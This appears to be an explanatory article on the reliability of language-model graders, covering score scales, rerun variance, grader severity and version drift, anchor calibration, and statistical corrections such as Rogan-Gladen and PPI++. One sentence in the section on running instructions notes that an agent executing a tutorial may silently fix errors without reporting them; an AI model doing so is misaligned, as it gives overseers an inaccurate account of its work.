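*Hierarchical Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) has a grader choose the best of four how-to answers based on relevance, coherence, fluency and usefulness. This takes readability into account, but the grader has no reference and must choose a winner even if all four answers are wrong. A developer who cares about clarity should therefore still require answers to pass the failure test, then score clarity separately among those that pass.

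### When would running the instructions settle more?

For commands and code, running the instructions can replace much of the grader's judgment. A developer could test the Git answers like this:

1. Create a practice repository with two commits, the second of which changes a line in a file.
2. Run the commands in the answer exactly as written.
3. Check whether the first commit is now the current one, whether the file still contains the changed line, and whether the change is staged.

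A and B pass all three checks, and C fails the last two. D fails only the last, so the developer still has to decide whether staging is required. The result doesn't depend on the grader's knowledge of Git or on how confident the tutorial sounds. Running the reference answer first would also reveal whether it contained `--hard` by mistake.

Running the instructions reveals only the failures that the checks afterward can detect. A test that checked only whether the last commit was gone would pass C. The practice repository should also include other likely situations, such as uncommitted edits, because a command can be safe in one state and destructive in another. If a language-model agent runs the tutorial instead of a script doing so, it may fix a mistake or fill in a missing step without reporting it, which would make the tutorial appear better than it is.

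Some physical tasks allow a similar test. Rahmani and colleagues describe *Embodied Agent Interface*, an earlier benchmark that runs a model's plan in a simulated household and uses the result to label steps as missing, unnecessary or out of order. Most everyday procedures have no such simulator, and some, such as selling an apartment, are impractical to carry out just to test an answer. Chang and colleagues warn that How2Score doesn't replace expert review or execution where safety matters.

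Running the commands also leaves parts of a tutorial untested. B would pass in the practice repository even if its warning about shared commits were false, because none of its commands depends on the warning. For technical tutorials, the best approach is to run whatever can be run and use the failure grader for the remaining claims, with Git's manual in the prompt so that the grader doesn't have to rely on a short reference.

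## How much does the score change when the answer stays the same?

A language-model grader can give different scores to the same answer. The score can change when the developer asks for a number on another scale, runs the grader again, switches to another model or version, or leaves earlier gradings in the conversation. The usual precaution is to repeat the call and average the scores, but this helps mainly with the variation between runs.

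### The numerical scale

To compare scores from different scales, developers usually convert them to a common one:

converted score = 100 × (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

A 4 on a scale of 0 to 5 and an 8 on a scale of 0 to 10 both become 80. The conversion assumes that a grader would give an answer the same relative score on any scale.

*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with 13 scoring ranges. GPT-5-mini answered 2,284 questions from six benchmarks and then graded its own answers. The prompt asked for a single number between a minimum and a maximum, and only those two numbers changed. Across the other 12 ranges, 14.2% of the converted scores differed from the same answer's score on the 0-to-5 range by more than 10 points, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. The table pools the counts for five of the ranges.

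| Range | More than 10 points away | More than 20 points away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 9.6% | 3.9% |
| 0 to 100 | 10.7% | 4.3% |
| 0 to 1 | 15.6% | 5.7% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 19.4% | 7.5% |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 24.0% | 6.5% |

Few developers would choose the last two ranges, so the top rows are more useful. Those rows may still overstate the effect of the scale, because Kim and colleagues don't report a second run on the 0-to-5 scale, which would show how much scores vary when the scale stays the same.

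The scale mattered more for open-ended tasks. On four benchmarks of chat, writing and instruction-following, 19.9% of scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 11.8% on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and code. But on Arena-Hard, one of the chat benchmarks, the share was 9.9%, lower than on three of the four technical benchmarks. Rating a tutorial's overall quality is more like the open-ended tasks, and checking its final command is more like the technical ones.

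Scores changed a lot on some ranges with unusual maxima. Compared with the 0-to-100 scale, 59.2% of scores moved by more than 10 points on a range of 3.7 to 4.7, and 81.5% did on a range of 6.2 to 7.2. GPT-5-mini gave full marks to 78.9% of the answers on the 0-to-5 scale. On the range of 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 58.5% of them a 7.0, which converts to only 80 out of 100.

A preference for round numbers would explain the 7.0, but not the 4.6 that was most common on the other range. Two ranges with non-round maxima, 1.3 to 2.04 and 3.33 to 4.07, were about as stable as a range of 1 to 2. On both of those ranges, the grader's most common score was the true maximum, and stopping at the nearest round number would have lowered an answer's score by less than 10 points.

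One added sentence repaired much of the damage. It told the grader to give the maximum to a fully correct answer and the minimum to a completely incorrect one. Kim and colleagues compared it with a list of the permitted scores. These are the shares of answers on the 6.2-to-7.2 range whose scores were more than 10 points away from the 0-to-5 score:

| Benchmark | Range only | List of permitted scores | Maximum explained |
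|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 64.8% | 25.4% | 3.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 93.7% | 81.1% | 28.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 92.9% | 83.4% | 54.3% |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 97.1% | 93.7% | 71.6% |

The sentence works best where "fully correct" has a clear meaning, which is a good reason to describe what earns each level, as the 1-to-5 scale for the Git answers does. However, Kim and colleagues didn't test complete rubrics.

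Sensitivity to the scale also depends on the grader and the language of the prompt. On science and mathematics questions, changing the scale from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48 moved 5.3% of Qwen3.7-Plus's scores by more than 10 points, 12.7% of GPT-5.4's and 94.0% of Llama-3.1-70B's. When GPT-5-mini graded the code answers with Korean instructions, the share of scores that moved rose from 19.4% to 47.4%.

The eight models that Kim and colleagues compared kept the same ranking on two benchmarks under all six scales tested, even when their average score on Arena-Hard fell by almost 10 points. The choice of scale is therefore most likely to cause harm when a developer compares a score with a fixed pass mark or with a score from another scale.

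Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested which grading scale brings language models' scores closest to people's. They had twelve graduate students and six language models rate the same 150 items on three scales, and measured agreement with the intraclass correlation. This measure is 1 when scores are identical and, unlike ordinary correlation, falls when one rater is more severe than another.

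| Scale | Among people | Among models | Between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 |

Models agreed with people most on the 0-to-5 scale, but barely more than on the 0-to-100 scale. When Li and colleagues varied the temperature, one model's agreement with people on the 0-to-100 scale ranged from 0.704 to 0.784. Agreement fell further on the 0-to-10 scale, possibly because people were least consistent on it, though the models were most consistent on it. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot conversations, the 0-to-10 scale gave the best agreement of the three.

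A scale with five or six levels is still a sensible default for technical answers, mainly because someone can describe every level, which isn't possible for the 101 levels of a 0–100 scale. Using the same scale throughout a project matters more than which scale it is.

### Grading the same answer again

A grading model can give a different verdict when it grades the same answer again, unless the developer turns off the random sampling of words. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each on two tasks: deciding whether a news summary was consistent with its article, and choosing the better of two chatbot conversations. They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistent each model's verdicts were across runs.

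| Grader | Alpha on summaries | Alpha on conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

None of these values reaches the usual threshold of 0.8. Even Qwen3-32B, the most consistent, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations. On a third task, rating summaries from 1 to 5, self-consistency varied with the quality being rated and was especially low for fluency.

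Turning off sampling makes the verdict repeatable, but Haldar and Hockenmaier argue that it also makes the grader less accurate. Their balanced accuracy figures for the summaries barely support that claim.

| Grader | One run, with sampling | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

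Turning sampling off lost 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than the typical difference between two sampled runs. The majority vote gained 1.2 to 2.5 points, a more convincing difference, but took three times as much computation. A developer who can do only one run per answer loses almost nothing by turning sampling off.

Some newer models don't offer that choice. In *Beyond Unit Tests*, Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026) built a grader for a university machine-learning course. Students in the course submit notebooks that mix code, plots and written analysis. The system writes a rubric from the instructor's solution, then loosens any requirement that only that solution would meet. The researchers used four OpenAI models to grade 23 students' notebooks five times each.

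| Grader | Students with the same total in all five runs | Largest range for one student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65.2% | 1.0 point |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 47.8% | 3.0 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 13.0% | 6.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 13.0% | 5.0 points |

Hajizada and colleagues attribute most of the difference to temperature. The two GPT-4.1 models ran at 0, which nearly eliminates random sampling, while the GPT-5 models could not be set below 1.

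Requiring totals to match is a strict test because each total is the sum of 26 question scores. If the questions varied independently and changes never cancelled out, a 65.2% match would mean that each question kept its score about 98% of the time, and a 13.0% match would mean about 92%. GPT-5 was therefore fairly stable on single questions, but small changes accumulated over an assignment.

The researchers advise against using models without a low temperature setting unless someone adds stability checks and human review. This advice is reasonable when releasing grades from a single run. However, they compared only the GPT-4.1 models' grades with human grades, so their results can't show whether GPT-5's grades, averaged over repeated runs, would have been more accurate.

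For the scale experiment, Kim and colleagues report a temperature of 0 for all their graders, including GPT-5-mini, which didn't support that setting in the notebook study. Part of the 10% disagreement between ordinary scales could therefore be variation between runs. That variation can't explain why more than half of the scores on the 6.2-to-7.2 range were the same number.

Current models still give different scores to the same answer when the material is difficult. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote follow-ups to scientific papers, and a grader checked each submission against a long list of conditions agreed with the original scientists. There was no reference answer because nobody had done the research before. Two graders marked the same 52 submissions four times.

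| All four runs agreed on | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The overall grade | 86.5% | 57.7% |
| Whether the submission passed the integrity check | 86.5% | 69.2% |
| A single condition about the research direction | 89.7% | 94.9% |
| A single condition about integrity | 87.6% | 92.7% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was more consistent than GPT-6 Astra on single conditions but much less consistent on the overall grade. This happened because a submission must meet every condition to pass a check, so changing the verdict on one condition changes the result only if the submission meets all the others. Lee and colleagues suggest that more of Claude's changes fell on conditions that decided the result, while more of GPT-6 Astra's fell on submissions that had already failed for other reasons.

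GPT-6 Astra led partly because it was strict. Its repeated gradings always agreed on whether a submission passed both the integrity and completeness checks, but only because it never gave any submission a pass on both.

A technical tutorial that must meet every required point poses the same problem. A score that counts the points met changes less between runs than an all-or-nothing verdict. If one missing step makes the tutorial useless, the developer still needs the all-or-nothing verdict, and can use the extra runs on answers that fail by a single point.

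### Different graders, different severity

Replacing the grader can change scores far more than rerunning it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) treated 12 language models as if they were human examiners and measured how severely each one graded. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data, which prevents researchers from choosing the most flattering analysis afterwards. The models scored 2,377 student essays, 977 in Portuguese and 1,400 in English, three times each. One model became unavailable partway through and scored only the Portuguese essays.

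The size of the effects may differ for short technical answers, because essays are longer and the essay graders had a rubric but no reference answer. A reference answer should reduce the effect of a grader's severity when the question has one correct answer, but reduce it less when the score also covers explanation and clarity.

The Portuguese essays were practice answers for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which uses a scale from 0 to 1,000. The table shows six of the 12 graders.

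| Grader | Average difference from the human score | Correlation with the human score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most severe grader, would score a student 219 points lower on average than Llama 3.3 70B, the most lenient. A developer who chose a grader by correlation would see almost no difference between the two, and all 12 correlations fall between 0.47 and 0.56. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation and was still among the most severe graders.

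The human scores came from essay-correction websites that don't identify their markers, so zero on this scale is uncertain, but this doesn't affect the gaps between graders. The English essays had two trained human raters each, whose average scores differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the scale. Among the 11 remaining graders, the highest and lowest averages differed by 15% to 33% of the scale. The range of 11 graders will naturally exceed the gap between two people, but the graders still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the trained raters when Sunkavalli compared standard deviations.

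A grader's severity depends on both the grader and the prompt. Rewording a Portuguese rubric changed the graders' order from lenient to severe only slightly (Kendall's tau of 0.89), but rewording an English rubric changed it much more (0.56). A correction for severity that worked with one prompt may therefore fail with the next.

In the notebook study, too, GPT-4.1's totals on one set of archived lab tests correlated at 0.93 with the teaching staff's but differed from them by an average of 26.3 points out of 130. A correlation that high leaves little room for random disagreement, so most of the gap probably arose because one graded more harshly or the two used the scale differently.

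Sunkavalli also tested whether severity changes which grader looks best. He ranked the graders by weighted kappa, which responds to severity, then corrected for severity and ranked them again. Sixteen pairs of graders swapped order, but the largest reversal involved only 0.029 of kappa. Chance alone could have produced a reversal of up to 0.107, so the test could detect only those larger than about 0.11 and doesn't rule out smaller ones. The result also doesn't show whether severity changes the ranking of the models being graded.

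### New versions of the same grader

A developer can unintentionally change the grader by accepting an update. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of models from the same provider on the Portuguese essays.

| Change of version | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

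All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and they went in different directions. Claude Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much more severe with the next. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its students would have appeared to lose 133 points even if their writing was no worse. Similarly, a company that reruns test questions after every change to its system could blame its latest change for a drop that came from the grader.

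Weighted kappa, which tracks agreement with people, changed measurably in four of the five pairs. Sunkavalli had expected the shifts in severity to be "silent", meaning that this agreement would stay the same. But a developer needs to know the direction and size of a shift to correct the scores, and can't tell either from a fall in kappa.

All the models ran on one hosted platform, so the provider's software could have contributed to the shifts. The platform also withdrew his access to Claude Sonnet 4 during the study. He discovered this through a scheduled check in which he regraded the same 12 essays to catch such changes. The same concern led Chang and colleagues to train a fixed grader for How2Everything. Developers can avoid both problems by storing their own copy of an open model and the software that runs it.

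### Why averaging doesn't remove severity

A score can be split into three parts:

score = the score a careful person would give + severity + noise

The noise changes from run to run and averages out. Severity is the same in every run, so the average contains all of it.

Suppose a teacher gives candidate B, the correct Git tutorial, 80 out of 100. A grader that is 12 points too severe on average gives it 62, 74, 66, 73 and 65 in five runs. The average is 68, still 12 points too low. With a pass mark of 70, B passes in two of the five runs but fails on its average score. Averaging reduces the variation between runs but doesn't correct the grader's severity, so B wrongly fails more consistently.

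The typical error of an average of k runs is

√(severity² + noise² / k)

With a severity of 12 points and noise of 5 points, the error is 13.0 points for one run, 12.2 for five and 12.04 for 25. Going from five runs to 25 reduces the error by less than a fifth of a point.

In the Portuguese essay scores, Sunkavalli estimated how much of the variation came from each source.

| Source of variation | Share of the total |
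|---|---|
| Differences between essays and between essay topics | 60.2% |
| Severity of the grader | 16.7% |
| A grader's particular reaction to an essay or topic | 15.3% |
| Repeating the same grading | 7.8% |

Averaging repeated runs can reduce only the last of these. For most graders, much of that 7.8% came from the temperature of 0.7 in the main runs, so lowering the temperature would have removed that part at no extra cost. Changing the temperature shifted severity by no more than 9 points out of 1,000.

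A small grader can give almost perfectly consistent scores that are still far from the human scores. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B grade 300 answers from GPT-2, a very weak older model. Nine people also scored the answers and agreed closely with one another.

| Grader | Same score in all three runs | Average difference from people, out of 100 | Correlation with people |
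|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97.3% | +23.0 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.3% | +9.5 | 0.34 |

Running these graders a second or third time would have revealed almost nothing about their error. Subtracting a constant from their scores would not be enough to correct it, because the low correlations show that the graders often disagreed with people about which answers were better.

### Calibrating with anchor answers

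To correct for a grader's severity, the developer needs an anchor set, which is a set of answers that people have already scored. The grader scores the same answers, and the developer calculates how far its scores are above or below the human scores on average, then corrects all its later scores by that amount. For the grader that is 12 points too severe, this adds 12 points and brings B back to 80.

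Sunkavalli tried this after the pre-registered part of his study, measuring the typical error on 400 essays that were not in the anchor set.

| Anchor essays | Typical error, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| 10 | 167 |
| 30 | 162 |
| 100 | 160 |

Using ten anchor essays gave more than three-quarters of the improvement that using 100 did. Sunkavalli recommends 30 to 100, which is sensible because a small sample can be unrepresentative. With 100 anchors, a method that also stretches or compresses the grader's scale reduced the error to 154, but there wasn't enough data to establish that it was better. A more flexible method, which matches the two distributions of scores point by point, did worse (178) because it overfit the anchor set.

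Most of the error remains in every case. Correcting the average doesn't remove the errors a grader makes on particular essays, and severity can also depend on the quality of the answer. On two of the four sets of English essays, the graders were more severe with good essays than with weak ones, relative to the human scores. One set showed no such pattern and another showed the opposite. A constant correction would be too large for some essays and too small for others, so an anchor set should include good, middling and bad answers.

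With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on their human scores but failed on Nova Lite's. Calibration with 100 anchors reduced this share to 10%, but the share that Nova Lite wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%. About a quarter of the essays were still on the wrong side of the mark, which is too many for a grader that works unsupervised.

An anchor set also reveals when the grader has changed. Scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions would have detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points in Claude Opus, would have taken about 100 essays. Recalibrating each version on 100 anchor essays almost completely removed the false 133-point decline, leaving a typical error of about 7 points in the comparison.

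Anchors work only if they resemble the answers the developer wants to grade. For technical questions, the anchor set should contain technical answers, including a fair share of plausible failures like candidate C. The anchors should also be graded with the same prompt and scale as the other answers, because changing the rubric can change how severe a grader is. When Sunkavalli replaced a five-part rubric with one asking for a single overall score, the severity of some graders changed by more than three-quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores.

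### Spill-over between sub-scores

Many graders score several qualities in one reply, such as accuracy, completeness and clarity. A good overall impression can raise all the scores, so a clearly written answer may also get a high score for accuracy. Researchers who study human examiners call this a halo effect.

Sunkavalli looked for spill-over among the five sub-scores that the Brazilian exam requires. Essays that are good in one respect tend to be good in others, so he measured the correlation left after accounting for each essay's overall quality. His planned comparison suggested slightly more spill-over among language models than among trained people. But the models graded Portuguese essays and the people graded English ones, with different rubrics.

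When he repeated the comparison on two sets of English essays, with the same rubric for everyone, the result reversed. On the first set, the models' median correlation was 0.19, while the human raters' values were 0.36 and 0.47. On the second, the models' median was 0.37, and the human raters' values were 0.53 and 0.59. He considers the question unresolved because the values depend heavily on how they are calculated.

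Asking for each sub-score in a separate call has firmer support than the comparison with people. It cut the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell in five of the six inexpensive models he tested. For a tutorial, correctness and clarity are the most important scores to separate, since C is clear and destructive. Two calls cost more than one, but they keep the grader from writing the accuracy score just after praising the explanation.

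### Earlier gradings in the conversation

The grading call described earlier starts afresh each time, but a teacher who pastes one answer after another into a chat window leaves the earlier answers and grades in the model's context. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects grades on 50 reports by graduate students in software engineering. Grok 4.1 Fast graded the reports separately, then with the history left in, first in alphabetical order and then in reverse. The researchers ran each arrangement three times at a temperature of 0 and averaged the grades.

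Leaving in the history significantly changed the grades in both orders. The overall level of grades didn't differ significantly between the two orders, but the students' rankings differed. Zhou and colleagues used a form of the intraclass correlation that ignores differences in severity to measure how well the rankings matched.

| Arrangements compared | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Alphabetical and reverse order, both with history | 0.53 |
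| Reverse order with history, and separate grading | 0.51 |
| Alphabetical order with history, and separate grading | 0.37 |

When Grok graded a larger set of 180 reports separately several times, the lowest value between two runs was 0.67. Averages of three runs should normally agree better than single runs, so the lower values in the table are good evidence that the history had an effect. A student's relative position could then depend partly on classmates' file names.

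The evidence that history makes the grades worse is weaker. Separate grading placed 41.7% of the reports with low human grades in the bottom fifth, compared with 33.3% and 25.0% for the two orders with history. Those percentages would fit five, four and three reports out of 12, a difference too small to support a conclusion. Zhou and colleagues also don't report whether history made the grader harsher or more lenient, and they tested its effect on only one model.

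Starting a new conversation for each student is free and removes the problem, so there is little reason to wait for stronger evidence. One student's related answers can still be graded in the same call. Hajizada and colleagues do this deliberately, because a later answer may be correct only given an earlier choice. For example, suppose one Git question asks the reader to undo a commit and the next asks how to commit the changes again. A reader who used candidate D has to stage the files first, while one who used candidate A does not. To grade the second answer, the grader needs to see that reader's first answer but not other readers' answers.

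## When does grader error change which model looks better?

A grader that is equally severe with every model lowers all their scores but doesn't change their ranking. The ranking can change when the grader makes more mistakes in one model's favour than in another's. Running the grader again doesn't reveal this kind of error, and a high overall accuracy can hide it.

### How unequal errors reverse the order

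Let θ (theta) be a model's true accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct. The grader accepts a share q1 of the correct answers (its sensitivity) and rejects a share q0 of the wrong ones (its specificity), so it also accepts 1 − q0 of the wrong answers. The model's score p, the share of all its answers that the grader marks correct, is therefore

p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0)

Suppose model A answers 70% of 200 questions correctly and model B answers 65% correctly. The grader accepts 90% of the correct answers from both. It rejects 90% of A's wrong answers but only 70% of B's, because B's errors appear in fluent tutorials like Git candidate C.

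| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 140 | 130 |
| Correct answers the grader accepts | 126 | 117 |
| Wrong answers | 60 | 70 |
| Wrong answers the grader accepts | 6 | 21 |
| Score | 132/200 = 66% | 138/200 = 69% |

B scores three points higher than A although its true accuracy is five points lower. If the grader had accepted B's wrong answers at the same rate as A's, B would have scored 62% and A would have led by four points. When the error rates are the same for both models, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by q1 + q0 − 1, which is 0.8 here. Equal error rates therefore shrink the gap but can't reverse it, as long as the grader does better than chance. In this example, B overtakes A once the grader accepts more than about 21% of B's wrong answers.

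The grader's results on the usual checks would not cause concern. It judges 86.5% of all 400 answers correctly, and its F1 for identifying correct answers is 0.90.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) gives the general rule that the error in a measured difference is the difference between the two signed errors. Epidemiologists have long known this rule. The grader scores A four points too low and B four points too high, so A's measured lead falls by eight points, from +5 to −3. In the study by Feng and colleagues, errors that all went in one direction similarly distorted the choice between confidence rules.

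Crayton's own data compare prompts instead of models. An automatic scorer checked six models' answers about invented cities, films and scientists for unsupported claims. Its F1 was 0.916 over 288 answers, but the share of sound answers it wrongly flagged ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six kinds of prompt. Those rates come from few answers (33.3% is 7 out of 21), and the differences between them were not statistically significant. A larger check on 300 matched cases is more convincing. One prompt raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer, but by only 2.3 according to the language model used as the reference rater. None of the three comparisons in that check changed sign.

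### Correcting the scores

A developer who knows the grader's error rates can solve the equation for the true accuracy:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

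People have to mark a sample of answers to find the error rates, and they may be tempted to do this for only one model and reuse those rates for others. The table shows the effect on A and B.

| Error rates in the correction | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66% | 69% |
| A's rates for both models | 70% | 73.75% |
| Each model's own rates | 70% | 65% |

Correcting with A's rates makes B's false lead slightly larger. Because the grader is lenient towards B, the corrected score overstates B's accuracy by 8.75 points.

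Prediction-powered inference, a newer method, doesn't need the error rates. People mark a random sample of the model's answers, and the developer adds the average gap between the human and machine marks to the machine's score:

estimate = grader's score on all answers + (people's score on the sample − grader's score on the sample)

If people accept 62% of a sample of B's answers and the grader accepts 67% of the same sample, the estimate for B is 69 + (62 − 67), or 64%. A refined version, PPI++, gives the grader an adjustable weight λ:

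estimate = people's score on the sample + λ × (grader's score on all answers − grader's score on the sample)

With λ = 1, this is the first formula. PPI++ sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a grader with a J near 0 gets almost no weight and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human marks. The Rogan-Gladen correction has no such safeguard. It divides by J, so a J of 0.1 multiplies any error in the numerator by ten.

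The two methods assume different things about the labelled sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the Rogan-Gladen correction still works when the shares of correct answers in the sample and the test differ, provided that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Prediction-powered inference can be biased when those shares differ. It is the better choice for a random sample of the model's own answers, but a poor one for a collection of hard cases assembled earlier. With either method, a developer can't use A's labels to correct B's score. People score A 4 points higher than the grader does, and wrongly applying that correction to B would give 73%.

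### What happens on real questions

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested these corrections in simulations where the true gap between two models was five points. In one set, J was 0.3 for the first model and as high as 0.6 for the second. When J differed most, a Rogan-Gladen correction that applied one model's error rates to both models gave a gap further from the truth than the raw scores did. PPI++, using labeled answers from each model, gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true gap about 95% of the time.

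The simulations suited PPI++, so the tests on real questions are more informative. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark whose answer key gives the true accuracy. The graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning without its final letter and decided whether it led to the correct answer. They didn't have the key, so they graded without a reference. The table shows Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with J for each model below.

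| | Maths, Mistral Large | Maths, Gemma 4 | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +0.3 | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| No correction | −4.6 | −3.8 | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's rates for both | −8.9 | −5.7 | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, each model's own rates | −3.7 | −0.8 | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, each model's own labels | −0.7 | −0.4 | +14.2 | +13.3 |
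| J for Gemma 3 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| J for Qwen | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.53 |

In biology, the raw scores put the weaker model more than 11 points ahead, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. The shared correction made this reversal larger. Using each model's own rates removed the false certainty, but the interval with Mistral Large ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points, too wide to show which model was better. Only PPI++ identified the better model, but its estimate of the lead was almost three times too large.

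The graders' sensitivity differed more between the two models than their specificity did, although Fiedler stresses their low specificity on Gemma 3's answers. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct biology answers and 74.6% of Gemma 3's. If it had accepted Gemma 3's correct answers at the same rate as Qwen's, the error equation would put Gemma 3 about three points ahead. Favouritism towards a grader's own model family can't be the cause, because Gemma 4 made the same mistake against Gemma 3.

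The PPI++ estimates were off by similar amounts with both graders. This suggests that the labelled third of the questions happened to suit Gemma 3, since PPI++ relies mostly on the labels when J is low.

Large errors can also cancel. On law questions, Mistral Large scored each model about 39 points too high, but the raw gap between the models was +2.5 points, close to the true gap of +2.6. Fiedler attributes this to luck, and a developer who saw only the scores could not have distinguished it from good grading.

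Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J with a confidence interval. A large difference is a good reason not to share error rates between models. A small difference doesn't prove that sharing is safe. For the maths questions, the intervals included zero, but the shared correction still did harm. Developers who grade against references should see far higher values of J than these, but whether the models' ranking reverses depends on the difference in J between them, which a reference reduces but may not eliminate.

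### How many labels a correction needs

A corrected score is less certain than it looks, because the error rates in it are estimates too. Lee and colleagues build a confidence interval from this variance:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / J²

Here n is the number of answers the grader marks, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of answers that people labelled wrong and correct. In a simulation of 1,000 graded answers with 200 labels, intervals that ignored grading error almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the errors happened to cancel. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

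For models A and B, the formula gives a standard error of about 5.1 points on the corrected difference with 200 labels per model (half correct, half wrong), even with unlimited graded answers. The 95% interval would be roughly 10 points either way, too wide to confirm a five-point lead.

With so many labels, a developer could skip the grader and report the human marks. Lee and colleagues worked out when correcting the grader's results is more precise than using the same number of human marks alone. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%. None of seven graders, including Claude Opus 4.6, met the condition on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two anonymous answers. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

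A correction based on too few labels can make a ranking worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six Chatbot Arena models on 100 random splits of the data and counted how often the whole order matched the ranking from human votes.

| Grader | Share of data labelled | Exact order, uncorrected | Exact order, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
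| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's ranking was already mostly right, so the correction added more error through noise than it removed by reducing bias. The correction helped when there were four times as many labels. The uncorrected figure also fell in the last row, probably because fewer answers were left for the test.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative for small samples. Its method estimates the model's failure rate and the grader's error rates together, and keeps the error rates within a range that the labels make plausible. This adds a little bias but reduces noise. The method cut the mean squared error of the failure rate estimate by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when it also grouped answers by the grader's confidence. These results concern one model's failure rate,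 and a developer comparing two models would still need labels for each.

### Separating severity from favouritism

When several graders mark the same answers on a scale, a statistical model can separate harmless severity from the errors that reverse rankings. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describe one. In simplified form,

score = baseline + severity of the grader + quality of the model + the grader's particular reaction to that model

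Subtracting one model's score from another's removes the baseline and the grader's severity. This leaves the true difference in quality plus the difference in how the grader reacts to each model, and only the difference in reactions can distort the comparison. The full version can add terms for each question and for length. It treats the marks as steps on a hidden continuous scale and gives a range of plausible values for every term.

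In one example, human and machine graders had a Krippendorff's alpha below zero, meaning they agreed less than expected by chance. Removing each grader's severity raised alpha substantially, so most of the disagreement came from consistent differences in strictness. All the examples use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how large these effects are in practice. The statistical model also needs human marks, or some other standard, to determine which grader is right when two disagree. Sunkavalli's inconclusive test for reversals doesn't show whether grader error changes which model looks better, because he ranked the graders rather than the models they grade.

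### Random error and the number of questions

Random error on a numerical score behaves differently, because it favours neither model on average. It does make the measured difference less precise, and so does the choice of questions, since one model may be better on some and worse on others. If each answer gets k gradings and the test has n questions,

standard error = √[(variance of true differences + 2 × grading variance / k) / n]

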